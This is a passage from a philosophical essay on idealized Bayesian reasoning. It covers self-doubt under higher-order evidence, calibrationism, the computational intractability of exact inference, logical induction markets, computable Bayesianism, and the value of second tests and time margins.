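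Christensen replies that this differs from an ordinary Dutch book, in which logic alone guarantees the loss. Here, the loss also depends on the contingent fact that the agent is coherent, which the bookmaker knows. He also asks what evidence could justify the agent's certainty about itself. A record without errors doesn't show that the agent's latest proof is sound, and feeling lucid doesn't rule out a drug that impairs reasoning but leaves that feeling intact.

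An agent that is modest about its abilities in general but certain of each theorem it proves can draw unjustified conclusions about its own reliability. Suppose it begins by thinking that it has a 99% chance of getting any one theorem right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting 10,000 theorems right is then less than 1 in 10^43. If it proves 10,000 theorems and is certain of each, it has to conclude that it was either extraordinarily lucky or far better at logic than it had thought, even though nobody has checked its proofs. Christensen compares this to a driver who reads the fuel gauge to find out both how much fuel there is and what the gauge shows, then concludes from the perfect match that the gauge is accurate.

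This objection is strong against an agent that learns theorems by proving them, but an ideal agent may not learn them that way.

### Certainty without proof

In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz raises a puzzle about the colleague's report. Since T is a logical truth, everything entails it, including the report. It is hard to see how evidence that entails T could justify lower confidence in T. Conditioning on the report also leaves the probability of T at 1, as conditioning on any evidence would.

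Schwarz holds that an ideal agent is certain of T simply because it is coherent, and that it is a mistake to assume the agent bases this belief on a proof. The agent was already certain of T before the coffee. It knows whatever follows from what it knows, so it doesn't need reasoning to extend its knowledge. Evidence that its reasoning is unreliable therefore has no bearing on its confidence in T.

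Such an agent might still write out proofs to test its skill. If 10,000 proofs all ended in statements it already knew to be true, it could reasonably infer that it was good at proofs. This inference would not be circular, because the agent's knowledge of those statements would not depend on the proofs. The agent could also take the colleague seriously and have 99% credence that the drug had damaged its ability to write proofs, while remaining certain of T.

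This answers the argument in the case of the first section's ideal agent, which is logically omniscient and knows its own credences exactly. Whether a set of credences obeys the axioms of probability is a mathematical question, so an agent that knows its credences and all of mathematics knows that it is coherent. It can doubt its proofs, but it can't suspect that the drug has made its present credences incoherent.

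However, the answer assumes that the agent knows its own credences, which is true only by stipulation. Christensen can ask what entitles the agent to be certain of them, and Savage admitted that he could determine his own only roughly. If the agent could be wrong about its credences, it could also wonder whether the drug had disturbed them.

Schwarz was more sympathetic to doubt in an earlier post, *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, where he suggests that ideal agents who don't know they are ideal should compensate for possible faults. For instance, someone with a perfect memory shouldn't trust it after receiving strong evidence of tampering. That seems right about memory, because a coherent agent can be unsure of what happened yesterday. But in the earlier post he gives the same advice for suspected errors in arithmetic, and an agent that followed it there would become incoherent.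 The later post is more convincing about the ideal agent, provided the agent has the self-knowledge just described.

### Reasoning that ignores self-doubt

In *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012), Chalmers keeps both verdicts by distinguishing two kinds of rational credence. He considers John, who has taken a drug that makes people incompetent at arithmetic, and asks how confident John should be that 57 + 65 = 122. The ordinary principles of arithmetic support certainty. But under what Chalmers calls a level-crossing principle, beliefs about one's own abilities constrain beliefs about other things. He thinks this principle overrides the arithmetical ones when they conflict, so John's credence should be no higher than 50%.

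Chalmers then imagines a thinker called Achilles who sometimes ignores level-crossing principles. Achilles may come to believe that he is bad at logic, but he keeps drawing logical conclusions as before. If he is otherwise fully rational, this "insulated" reasoning gives him at least as many true beliefs as a fully rational thinker would reach from the armchair, and more when the evidence that he reasons badly is misleading. If Achilles were drugged but in fact immune, he would remain certain of T. Chalmers regards this as a limited irrationality, but he finds insulated credences more useful for much theoretical work. They are also closer to what theorists usually mean when they say that rational agents are certain of logical truths.

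Chalmers stipulates that Achilles can neither introspect nor perceive anything while his reasoning is insulated. Otherwise, Achilles could learn that he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false, notice that he believes T, and infer that T is false. The ideal agent of the first section, by contrast, always knows its own credences. It is certain of T and knows that it is, so it would give zero credence to the claim that all its mathematical beliefs are false.

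### The best update and the best plan

A person who depends on proofs can't adopt an ideal agent's certainty just by deciding to. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield mentions a distinction from her earlier work between the update procedure that is best to follow and the one that is best to plan to follow. The two can differ when someone may fail to carry out the plan.

Suppose the drug leaves affected people no better than chance at telling whether a statement is a theorem, while immune people always get it right. Someone who has taken the drug then has a 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% chance of judging correctly. The table compares three policies for such a person by Brier score, where lower is better.

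| Policy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Be certain of whichever verdict is correct, and always succeed | 0 |
| Be certain of whichever verdict one's reasoning supports | 0.495 |
| Give 50.5% to whichever verdict one's reasoning supports | 0.25 |

The first policy is the best to follow. But a drugged person who plans to follow it will follow the second instead, since she can't tell a correct verdict from one that only seems correct. The third is the best of the plans she can rely on herself to carry out. The immune minority would do better with the second policy, but they don't know they are immune.

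In a comment on Schwarz's earlier post, the philosopher Declan Smithies takes a similar view. He thinks ideal standards require always believing what the evidence supports, even after receiving evidence of a mistake. But he says that when people can't reliably meet those standards, trying to do so tends to make their beliefs less rational than if they followed more achievable ones.

### Matching credence to reliability

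The 50.5% in the third policy comes from applying calibrationism, the view that people should respond to higher-order evidence by aligning their credences with their reliability (Ye, *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*). Roush's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the underlying idea as treating ourselves like measuring instruments and aiming to be calibrated. If a doctor discovers that only half of the patients to whom she gives a 90% chance of illness are ill, she can recalibrate by lowering such estimates to 50%, but Dawid's coherent forecaster could not recalibrate in this way.

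Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the error of ignoring how common something is when interpreting new evidence. Someone at the clinic who made this error would match her credence to the test's reliability and conclude that a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill, instead of 50%.

The same correction applies to proofs. Suppose a mathematician is working through exercises that say "prove or disprove", and knows that 80% of the statements are theorems. Let p be her credence in a statement before she tries to prove it, and let r be the chance that her verdict is right, which is the same whether or not the statement is a theorem. If she seems to find a proof, her new credence should be

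p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

With p at 0.8 and r at 0.505, this is about 80.3%. Simple calibrationism would give 50.5%. Schoenfield likewise says that anyone who knows her instrument does no better than chance should return to the credence she had before the reading.

An ideal agent has a credence of 1 in T before it writes any proof, so p is 1 and the formula gives 1 for any value of r above zero. Once we take base rates into account, then, treating the agent as an instrument leads to Schwarz's conclusion that evidence about its proofs should not affect its certainty.

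Simple calibrationism can also give too little weight to the quality of the reasoning. Christensen describes two people who reach the same conclusion with the same confidence, one through flawless logic and the other through her usual mistakes. Both have the same evidence about their own reliability, so a rule based only on that evidence would give them the same credence. He thinks the first person's belief is still more rational. Ye proposes a revised version of calibrationism to address the traditional version's difficulties.

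Schoenfield finds a further problem when the doubt concerns what the evidence supports. A pilot reads her gauges, concludes that they support her having enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, and then hears that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. If she thought beforehand that she had a 50% chance of having enough fuel, many philosophers would say that she should return to 50%. Treating her conclusion as an instrument reading gives this result only if she began with a 50% credence that the gauges supported having enough fuel and a 50% credence that they supported not having enough. But then her rational credence that she had enough fuel, given the gauges alone, would also be 50%, so the gauges would support neither answer, and she could work out that her conclusion about them was false.

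Schoenfield tentatively proposes changing what the instrument measures. The pilot is unsure when she first reads the gauges, but careful reflection would give her a definite answer. When she reasons, she updates her instant credences on her reflective ones, and she stops relying on the reflective ones once she hears about the oxygen. This is a plausible account of what people do when they doubt themselves, but it doesn't apply to an ideal agent, which doesn't need to stop and think.

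### Reasoning as a Bayesian and believing that one should

An agent can reason as a Bayesian, keeping its credences coherent and always conditioning, without believing that this is the best way to reason. It might have no opinion about either practice. Someone can also be convinced that everyone ought to condition, yet often fail to do it.

Believing that one should reason as a Bayesian requires further assumptions, for example that the true hypothesis is among those one considers, or that one can learn nothing without new observations. A limited agent has good reason to doubt the second assumption. If a person can't factor a large number but has a program that can, she can reasonably prefer the program's answer to her own credences. She could also improve those credences by thinking longer, without observing anything new about the number.

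Doubts about the first assumption can also be justified, as shown by the agent that keeps switching between believing that a fair coin has a bias of 0.3 and believing that it has a bias of 0.7. An observer might advise it to give each hypothesis a probability of 50% and stop updating. An ideal agent would reject this advice because it is certain that one of the two hypotheses is true. Its confidence in its method therefore comes from its prior and doesn't independently support the method or the prior.

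Now suppose the drugged agent stays certain of T but comes to believe that it ought not to be. According to Titelbaum's Akratic Principle, it is never rational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. He uses this principle to argue for the Fixed Point Thesis, that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves mistakes of rationality. He begins with a special case, which in this example goes as follows.

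1. Suppose that rationality requires the agent to be certain of T but also permits it to believe that this certainty is forbidden.
2. If the agent has that belief and is not certain of T, it lacks an attitude that rationality requires.
3. If it has that belief and is certain of T, it violates the Akratic Principle.
4. Either way, the agent's state is not permitted, which contradicts the supposition.

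So if certainty is required, no evidence can make it rational for the agent to believe that certainty is forbidden. Titelbaum defends the wider thesis partly by considering the rule that we should believe what authorities tell us. If an authority says that it is irrational to believe testimony, anyone who follows the rule will believe this claim while also believing that it is irrational to believe it. The rule therefore needs exceptions for testimony about rationality.

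Titelbaum denies that people can rationally be wrong about what rationality requires. If they could, and rationality also required everyone to follow their own judgement about what it requires, its requirements could conflict. In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Field rejects Titelbaum's thesis and argues that it fails to resolve the conflict.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't settle the case of the drugged agent. It concerns truths about rationality that we can know without observation, whereas the colleague reported a fact about some coffee. The thesis implies that an agent is irrational if it is wrong about whether rationality requires certainty or doubt after such a report, but we need another argument to find out which is required.

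### A mistake, a cost or an inconsistency

Christensen concludes that the three principles remain ideals even though they conflict. Similarly, simplicity and fit with the data are both virtues in a theory, even when scientists have to trade one for the other. He calls the result Murphy's Law for epistemology. By this he means that if an agent might have made a mistake about T, its belief about T already falls short of some ideal. We could say that no agent with limited information is ideally rational, or that an ideally rational agent is sometimes incoherent. He suspects the choice between these descriptions is largely verbal.

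The conflict matters for anyone who treats the ideal agent as a model to imitate. In *When Epistemic Models Misfire*, Sturgeon distinguishes two approaches to improving one's beliefs. One says that people should try to become more like an ideally rational agent, and the other that they should choose the best improvement available to them, such as checking an inference, without aiming at perfection. The drug case supports the second approach, because a drugged mathematician who made herself certain of T would come closer to coherence but her beliefs would be less rational.

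None of this makes the definition of the ideal Bayesian agent inconsistent. An agent that is certain of every logical truth and knows its own credences can hear about the drug, accept that its proofs are probably unreliable and remain certain of T. An inconsistency appears only if we also require the agent to have evidence for its certainty about itself, or to depend on reasoning to discover logical truths. Christensen has good grounds for thinking that rational people should have such evidence about themselves, and people can't avoid depending on reasoning. So his argument shows that the Bayesian ideal leaves out part of what we mean by rationality, but not that an agent that fits the definition has made a mistake.

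The drugged mathematician should lose confidence in T even if she happens to be immune. If she had no other information about whether T was true, her confidence would end up close to 50%, even though she had proved T correctly. The evidence about the drug would have misled her, as a negative test can mislead a doctor into sending an ill patient home. Reviewing the same information wouldn't remove her doubt, since for all she knows the drug would spoil the review too. But premise 1 of the argument in the first section defines a mistake as a failure to do as well as one's information allowed, and her information included a correct proof. By that definition, her reasonable doubt would be a mistake.

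## What limited computation rules out

Unlike the drugged mathematician, the ideal agent has unlimited computing power. No physical machine, however fast, could come close to this, because some of the agent's calculations would take longer than the universe will last and others would never end.

### Too many numbers

Suppose the clinic's agent tracks 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient instead of one illness and one test. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and a full joint distribution assigns a probability to each. The probabilities sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers to specify. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. With 300 facts, the agent would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

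This count assumes that each fact may depend on any combination of the others. Many real problems have more structure. Suppose one of the 30 facts is whether a patient is ill, the other 29 are test results, and the tests err independently of one another both among ill patients and among healthy ones. The agent then needs only 59 numbers: the share of patients who are ill, and each test's false-positive and false-negative rates. It finds the posterior odds by multiplying the prior odds by 29 ratios, one per test, which can be done on a pocket calculator.

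### Small models with hard questions

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down a joint distribution, but calculating exact probabilities from it can still be hard. Arrows show which other variables each variable directly depends on, and a table gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of those other variables' values. Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

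The difficulty shows up in a puzzle where someone has to make 100 yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "choice 1 is yes, or choice 2 is no, or choice 5 is yes". We can turn the puzzle into a network by treating each choice as a fair coin toss, adding a variable for whether each condition holds, and combining those variables two at a time until a final variable is true exactly when all the conditions hold. Every probability table in this network is tiny, but the probability that the final variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who could calculate that probability exactly would know whether the puzzle had a solution.

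The agent can easily estimate that probability roughly by simulating the coins 10,000 times and counting how often all the conditions hold. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true value. That isn't precise enough to distinguish a puzzle with three solutions from a puzzle with none, but for many purposes that doesn't matter.

Rough estimates also become hard once the agent has to condition on evidence, as Dagum and Luby showed in 1993. If a fast method could estimate any conditional probability with an error always below 0.5, the agent could use it to solve the puzzle quickly. This is a very weak requirement, since answering 50% every time would never be off by more than 0.5. The agent first estimates the probability that choice 1 is "yes", given that all the conditions hold. If the puzzle has a solution, an estimate of at least 50% means the true probability is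 above zero, so some solution has "yes" for choice 1. An estimate below 50% means the true probability is below 1, so some solution has "no". The agent fixes choice 1 accordingly, adds it to the evidence and goes on to choice 2. After 100 estimates, every choice is fixed, and the agent can quickly check whether they satisfy the conditions. If they don't, the puzzle has no solution.

Both results concern the worst case over networks of any shape. When the arrows form a chain or a tree, exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, which is why the calculation for the clinic with 29 independent tests is fast. The results therefore show that a limited agent can't count on having a fast method for every problem it meets, but not that it will do badly on any particular one.

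### Priors that no program can calculate

The universal prior of AIXI, which gives some weight to every computable environment, can't be computed even with unlimited time. The proof is much like Oakes's argument against calibrated forecasters. Suppose a program could calculate a universal prior's predictions for sequences of 0s and 1s. We could then build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the program gives a probability of at most 60%. (There is always such a digit, and using 60% instead of 50% leaves room for rounding.) This sequence is computable, since we can use the program to compute it. But the program gives its first n digits a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ, which is below one in a million after 28 digits and keeps shrinking towards zero. A universal prior would give every computable sequence a fixed positive weight, so the program can't have been calculating one.

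The argument assumes that the prior must cover every computable possibility. A prior over a million specified programs with known running times is computable, but it may leave out the truth, as the prior of the agent with the coin did. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) still describes universal priors as a useful formal model of good prediction, which a limited reasoner might approach given enough time to think.

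### A digit of π

Unlimited computation also gives the ideal agent logical omniscience. To show what a limited reasoner lacks, Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then we have to look at the coin. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, in which case we can settle the question just by thinking.

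Let S be the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. A credence of 1/10 in S is incoherent, though it seems reasonable because nobody has calculated that digit. Probability theory requires that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. If S is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement entails it, including the statement that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of S as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so its credence in S must be 1. If S is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the credence in S must be 0. A person who can't calculate the digit has no way to tell which of the two credences is coherent.

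Incoherence leaves a person open to a Dutch book. Suppose she will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true. A bookmaker who knew that the digit was a 7 would buy tickets from her and gain 90 cents on each, and one who knew that it wasn't would sell them to her and gain 10 cents on each. In de Finetti's formulation, a Dutch book requires only that the bookmaker know a logical fact that the other person doesn't, a point that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits to Eells. However, a bookmaker who also can't calculate the digit doesn't know which side of the bet to take. If she also gives probability 1/10 to each of the other nine digits, her ten prices add up to $1, and he can't profit by trading all ten tickets at once.

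A credence of 1/10 also does better on the Brier score. Suppose she faces many questions of this kind, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. A credence of 1/10 each time gives an average score of 0.09. Certainty that the digit is not a 7 gives 0.1, and certainty that it is gives 0.9. Being certain of the correct answer every time would score 0, but she can't do that, just as the mathematician who had taken the drug couldn't.

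*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) argues that we can judge such credences only over a whole set of questions. For a single question, the best answer is the truth, and some short program prints it by luck. MacFie proposes comparing methods by how well they do on questions that come up in practice, given the computing time they use. If we judged methods by their worst case, the best one would answer 50% every time, unless we could solve the problem exactly. MacFie's approach makes sense of the 1/10, but it makes the credence depend on which set of questions we put S in. If we know that the digit is odd, for example, 1/5 seems better.

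### Good and Hacking

By 1950, the statistician I. J. Good had recognised that coherence conflicts with limited reasoning. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, and the idea that their probabilities can keep changing through thought alone goes back at least to him. A person who thinks longer about π may raise or lower her credence in S, and she may never finish.

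In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability. Under this theory, if A entails B, a reasoner may still consider A more probable than B until she has proved the entailment. This seems sensible, since nobody can take account of an entailment they haven't noticed. Once she has proved it, she must stop considering A more probable than B.

But the proposal doesn't specify which credences she should have beforehand, and those can greatly affect the ones she ends up with. Suppose she is considering ten claims about a huge number N: that it has a prime factor below 1,000, below 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. Each claim entails the next. If she hasn't noticed this, she might give each claim 50% and treat them as independent, which makes all 1,024 combinations of true and false equally probable. When she notices the entailments, only 11 combinations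 remain possible. The first claim is true in one of them and the last is true in ten, so her credence in the first claim falls to 9% and her credence in the last rises to 91%. With 99 claims, these figures would be 1% and 99%.

She has learned nothing about N itself, and it is absurd for her to become so confident just because the range is divided more finely. Her starting credences are at fault, since anyone who understood the ten claims would hardly treat them as independent. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that relaxing coherence until a proof arrives leaves open what to believe before then.

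### One small model at a time

Suppose an agent has a long list of models that might predict the weather. An ideal agent would keep a posterior for every model and average their forecasts. The agent in *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) can handle only two models at a time. It forecasts with its current model and picks one alternative from the list. It then multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to everything observed so far, and keeps the model with the higher result.

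In the earlier example, each day's weather matches the day before 80% of the time. If the agent's current model gives rain a 50% chance every day, a model with the 80% pattern will predict better. Each day the weather stays the same multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by 1.6, and each day it changes multiplies them by 0.4, so the odds typically grow by about 21% a day. Even if the agent initially thought the better model a thousand times less likely than the current one, it would typically consider it more likely after about 36 days.

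The agent will switch only when its search happens to find the better model. Laskey proves that if one model on the list is correct and the search returns to every model infinitely often, the agent's forecasts will approach those of the correct model. She also shows that a large gap between the agent's forecasts and the full average, which the agent can't compute, becomes less and less probable according to that average. But if the agent picks an alternative at random each day from a list of a million, it will wait an average of 2,700 years before considering any particular model. Laskey acknowledges that real forecasters "cannot wait until infinity" and that short-term performance depends on how the agent searches.

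The agent also needs an implausibly good memory, because it judges a new alternative model by working out what the model would have predicted on every past day. Laskey suggests that a forecaster could avoid this by consulting advisers who each keep a record of their own model's performance. She also considers an agent that judges an alternative only on data that arrive after the agent picks it. That agent can forget earlier data, but it may drop a correct model for one that does well for a while.

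### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book argument's requirement that nobody could make money from a reasoner's credences. They require only that no efficient computer program could keep doing so, and they call a reasoner that meets this standard a logical inductor.

The reasoner runs a market. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's credence. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell on day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

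A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the statements proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments on any day, while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market.

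Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover has proved the statement, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day, while its possible loss never exceeds what it spent before the proof. This market therefore fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, it spends $5. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, without showing which, the shares are worth at least $10.

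Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program lists all the efficient traders, gives each one several versions with different limits on its losses, and combines them into one trader in which those further down the list have less weight. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. These prices stop the combined trader from exploiting the market. If any trader on the list could exploit it, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

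The search for prices would fail if traders could react abruptly to prices. For example, a trader could buy the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, making money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

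A logical inductor eventually assigns sensible credences to statements like S. Suppose there is an endless series of statements, each about whether some very distant digit of π is a 7. A tenth of them are true, and no efficient trader can pick out a subset with a different proportion of true statements. If the market kept pricing these statements at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each and gain an average of 10 cents per share. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents and stay near it until the reasoner has the resources to work out the digits. So the reasoner is incoherent in the way that seemed sensible, and no efficient trader can exploit it.

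A logical inductor can also become confident in a statement before a theorem prover confirms it. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove this in general. The theorem prover can confirm it for any single input by running the program, but this takes longer and longer for later inputs. For large enough n, the logical inductor gives high credence to the statement about the nth input by day n, however many days the program would need to finish.

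### Calibrated eventually

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the limit. Suppose a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80% to infinitely many statements in a series, and the theorem prover can eventually settle each of them. If the share of true statements among them approaches a fixed value, that value is about 80%. Dawid's theorem guarantees only that a coherent forecaster is *certain* of being calibrated, whereas a logical inductor will in fact be calibrated if that share approaches a fixed value.

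Sensible credences can look badly calibrated if the share of true statements never settles toward a limit. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a group are true if a certain distant digit of π is even and false otherwise. A reasoner that can't calculate the digits should give each statement 50%. But the latest group always contains over 90% of the statements so far, so at the end of each group the overall share of true statements is either above 90% or below 10%. Anyone who checked the record at those points would find the 50% credences badly calibrated.

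A more serious weakness is that nobody can say in advance how long a logical inductor will take to reach good credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement and every margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of $1. A program could use such a rule to decide whether any given statement has a proof, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever misses a deadline. The search would find a proof if there was one. Otherwise the price would eventually miss a deadline, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

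The criterion also permits any prices on the first million days, because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. It therefore offers no guarantee to someone who needs a credence by a given date. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and can't direct its computation towards the question that matters for a decision.

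Some further improvement is impossible. MacFie quotes Kurt Gödel's suggestion that we can estimate probabilities for general claims about whole numbers. Gödel's example was that, for each n, there is at least one digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th digits of π. He thought the probability of this claim would approach 1 as we verified it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how far one would have to go for the probability to exceed 0.999. Garrabrant and colleagues report a result that makes the question look even harder. No computable method of refining credences can be coherent in the limit and also have its credence in *every* true claim of this kind approach 1 as it checks more cases. Logical inductors are coherent in the limit, and their credence in a true general claim that has no proof approaches a value below 1.

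### What a Turing machine could believe

Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, asks what remains of Bayesianism if we drop only the assumption that an agent can do what no computer could. The agent may have unlimited time and memory, but its credences and updates must be computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Lopez-Wild argues that people can do no more than such a machine, so a norm that no Turing machine could satisfy can't be a norm for people. He prefers this to setting more realistic limits on memory and speed, because those limits would make what is rational vary from one agent to another.

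Lopez-Wild's main theorem is that, in a wide range of cases, credences that are only finitely additive are not computable. Elga had given up countable additivity so that a coherent agent could doubt its eventual success. In de Finetti's lottery on the whole numbers, for example, a set of tickets may be infinite, so a machine computing its probability has to read the set's description bit by bit. After reading some finite part, the machine must give a first estimate that is less than 0.5 away from the right answer. Suppose it has read by then that the set includes tickets 1 to 1,000. The set might contain every ticket, with probability 1, or only those thousand, with probability 0, and no estimate is less than 0.5 away from both 0 and 1.

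Lopez-Wild concludes that a limited agent with coherent credences must respect countable additivity, so Elga's solution would not be available to people. This seems too strong. Suppose an agent considers only sets that it can describe in finitely many words, either as "these tickets" or as "all tickets except these". A trivial program can assign 0 to sets of the first kind and 1 to sets of the second. These credences are finitely additive but not countably additive. The theorem assumes that the machine receives each set as an endless list of partial information, which suits arbitrary infinite sets but not the sets people usually talk about.

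In ordinary cases, a computable agent can still condition. It divides the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together by the probability of the evidence, as the clinic's agent divides 0.09 by 0.18. This works if the agent can compute both probabilities and the evidence has a positive probability. But Lopez-Wild reports a proof by Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2019) that conditioning is not computable in general. Simple division doesn't work when the evidence had probability zero beforehand, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity. Nobody yet knows which rule a computable agent should follow when it can't condition, or how to compare the candidates. Lopez-Wild adds that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments for Bayesianism still lack computable versions.

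These results are useful mainly for showing what no one can be required to do. They help much less in working out what a person should do, because a Turing machine with unlimited time could calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, and by that standard even a credence of 1/10 in S falls short of what is possible.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A limited reasoner can revise a credence without learning anything new about the world, which the ideal agent never does. She may finish a calculation, notice an entailment or think of a new hypothesis. Suppose she has considered only biases of 0.3 and 0.8 for a coin, has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and then realises that the coin might be fair. The tosses she has already seen favour a fair coin over a bias of 0.3 by about 6,100 to 1, so she can correct her error at once. An ideal agent with the same two hypotheses could not correct it, because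 it never thinks of a hypothesis it hadn't considered from the start.

Scientists reason this way too. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, but they counted it as strong evidence for the theory once they saw that it explained the oddity. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian would have used the observation as soon as it was made. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem only in a weak sense, because they get better at finding patterns in old data but find their "theories" by brute force.

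A limited reasoner can learn from a calculation as she would from a medical test. If she gives credence 1/10 to a digit's being 7, her expected credence after calculating it is still 1/10, but she expects her Brier score to improve from 0.09 to 0, so the calculation is useful to her. An ideal agent gains nothing from the calculation because it already knows the digit.

Under the retraction test, a limited reasoner can make mistakes that the ideal agent can't. The doctor who miscalculated the probability of illness as 90% can go over the same figures and take it back. Someone who gives 1/10 to the thousandth decimal digit of π being a 7 will also take that back after checking with a computer, since the digit is a 9. The test counts both as mistakes, although only the doctor got a calculation wrong. The other person hadn't yet done one and chose a sensible credence in the meantime.

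## Redundancy and checking one's own work

Unlike the doctor who took a positive result to mean a 90% chance of illness, the ideal agent gains nothing from repeating its calculations. It may still order a second test for a patient, and it will leave early for the airport, though both can look like double-checking.

Redundancy can mean collecting more evidence, repeating a computation, or keeping a spare margin of time, money or strength. A fallible person can have reason to do all three. The ideal agent often has reason to collect more evidence and keep margins, but it never has reason to repeat a computation.

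### A second test

Suppose the clinic has a second test with the same error rates as the first, and the two tests err independently among both ill and healthy patients. A patient who has tested positive once has a 50% chance of being ill. A second positive result raises this to 90%, while a negative one lowers it to 10%, below the treatment threshold of 18%, so the agent sends the patient home. The second test lowers the expected loss for a patient with one positive result from 15 to 10.5.

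For a patient whose first result was negative, a positive second result would raise the chance of illness to only 10%. The agent would send her home either way, so the second test is worth nothing in her case. Across all patients, the second test lowers the average loss from 3.7 to 2.9.

Savage and I. J. Good each proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility for an agent that conditions on what it learns. Good's proof, from 1967, compares two quantities. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen result e. Then

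acting without looking: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

looking first: Σ P(e) × (the maximum over a of EU(a | e))

An agent that looks can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Looking can't be worse on average, because the agent could still choose the same act every time, and it is better on average if some result would change the agent's choice. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a test strip in bad light.

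The philosopher Wheeler traces the argument back to Ramsey and reports the traditional Bayesian view that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. If the second test costs 2 per patient, the agent should order it only for patients who tested positive, since it saves 4.5 for each of them and nothing for the others.

The theorem also assumes that the agent will use the evidence properly. Suppose a careless doctor mixes up positive and negative results for some of her patients. She then follows the worst rule from the first section for those patients, with an average loss of 25.3 instead of 3.7. If she does this with more than 29% of her patients, her average loss is above 10, and free evidence harms her because she would do better to ignore the tests and treat nobody.

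### Leaving early for the airport

In a 2011 Econlib post, an economist recalls Finis Welch's remark that anyone without an asymmetric loss function would miss half their flights. A loss function is asymmetric if it penalizes an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other. Someone who minded being ten minutes late and ten minutes early equally would aim to arrive exactly on time, and would be late about half the time.

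Suppose the travel time to the airport is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 minutes. Each extra minute the traveller allows is a loss of 1, and missing the flight is a loss of 500.

| Margin in minutes | Chance of missing the flight | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 |
| 15 | 16% | 94 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 41 |
| 45 | 0.13% | 46 |
| 60 | 0.003% | 60 |

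The best margin is about 34 minutes, which gives a 1.1% chance of missing the flight. An ideal agent would choose this margin too, without suspecting itself of any error. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Creating Friendly AI* that arriving early is the best decision for each trip, and not just a good general policy, even though it wastes time on most trips, because being five minutes late is so much worse than being five minutes early.

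Even with the best margin, a traveller will sometimes miss a flight. An introductory essay from the Global Priorities Project recommends making choices that could err in either direction, with catching trains and buying bicycle locks as examples. With a margin of 34 minutes, a traveller has about a one in three chance of catching 100 flights in a row, so catching them all is only weak evidence that she leaves too early.

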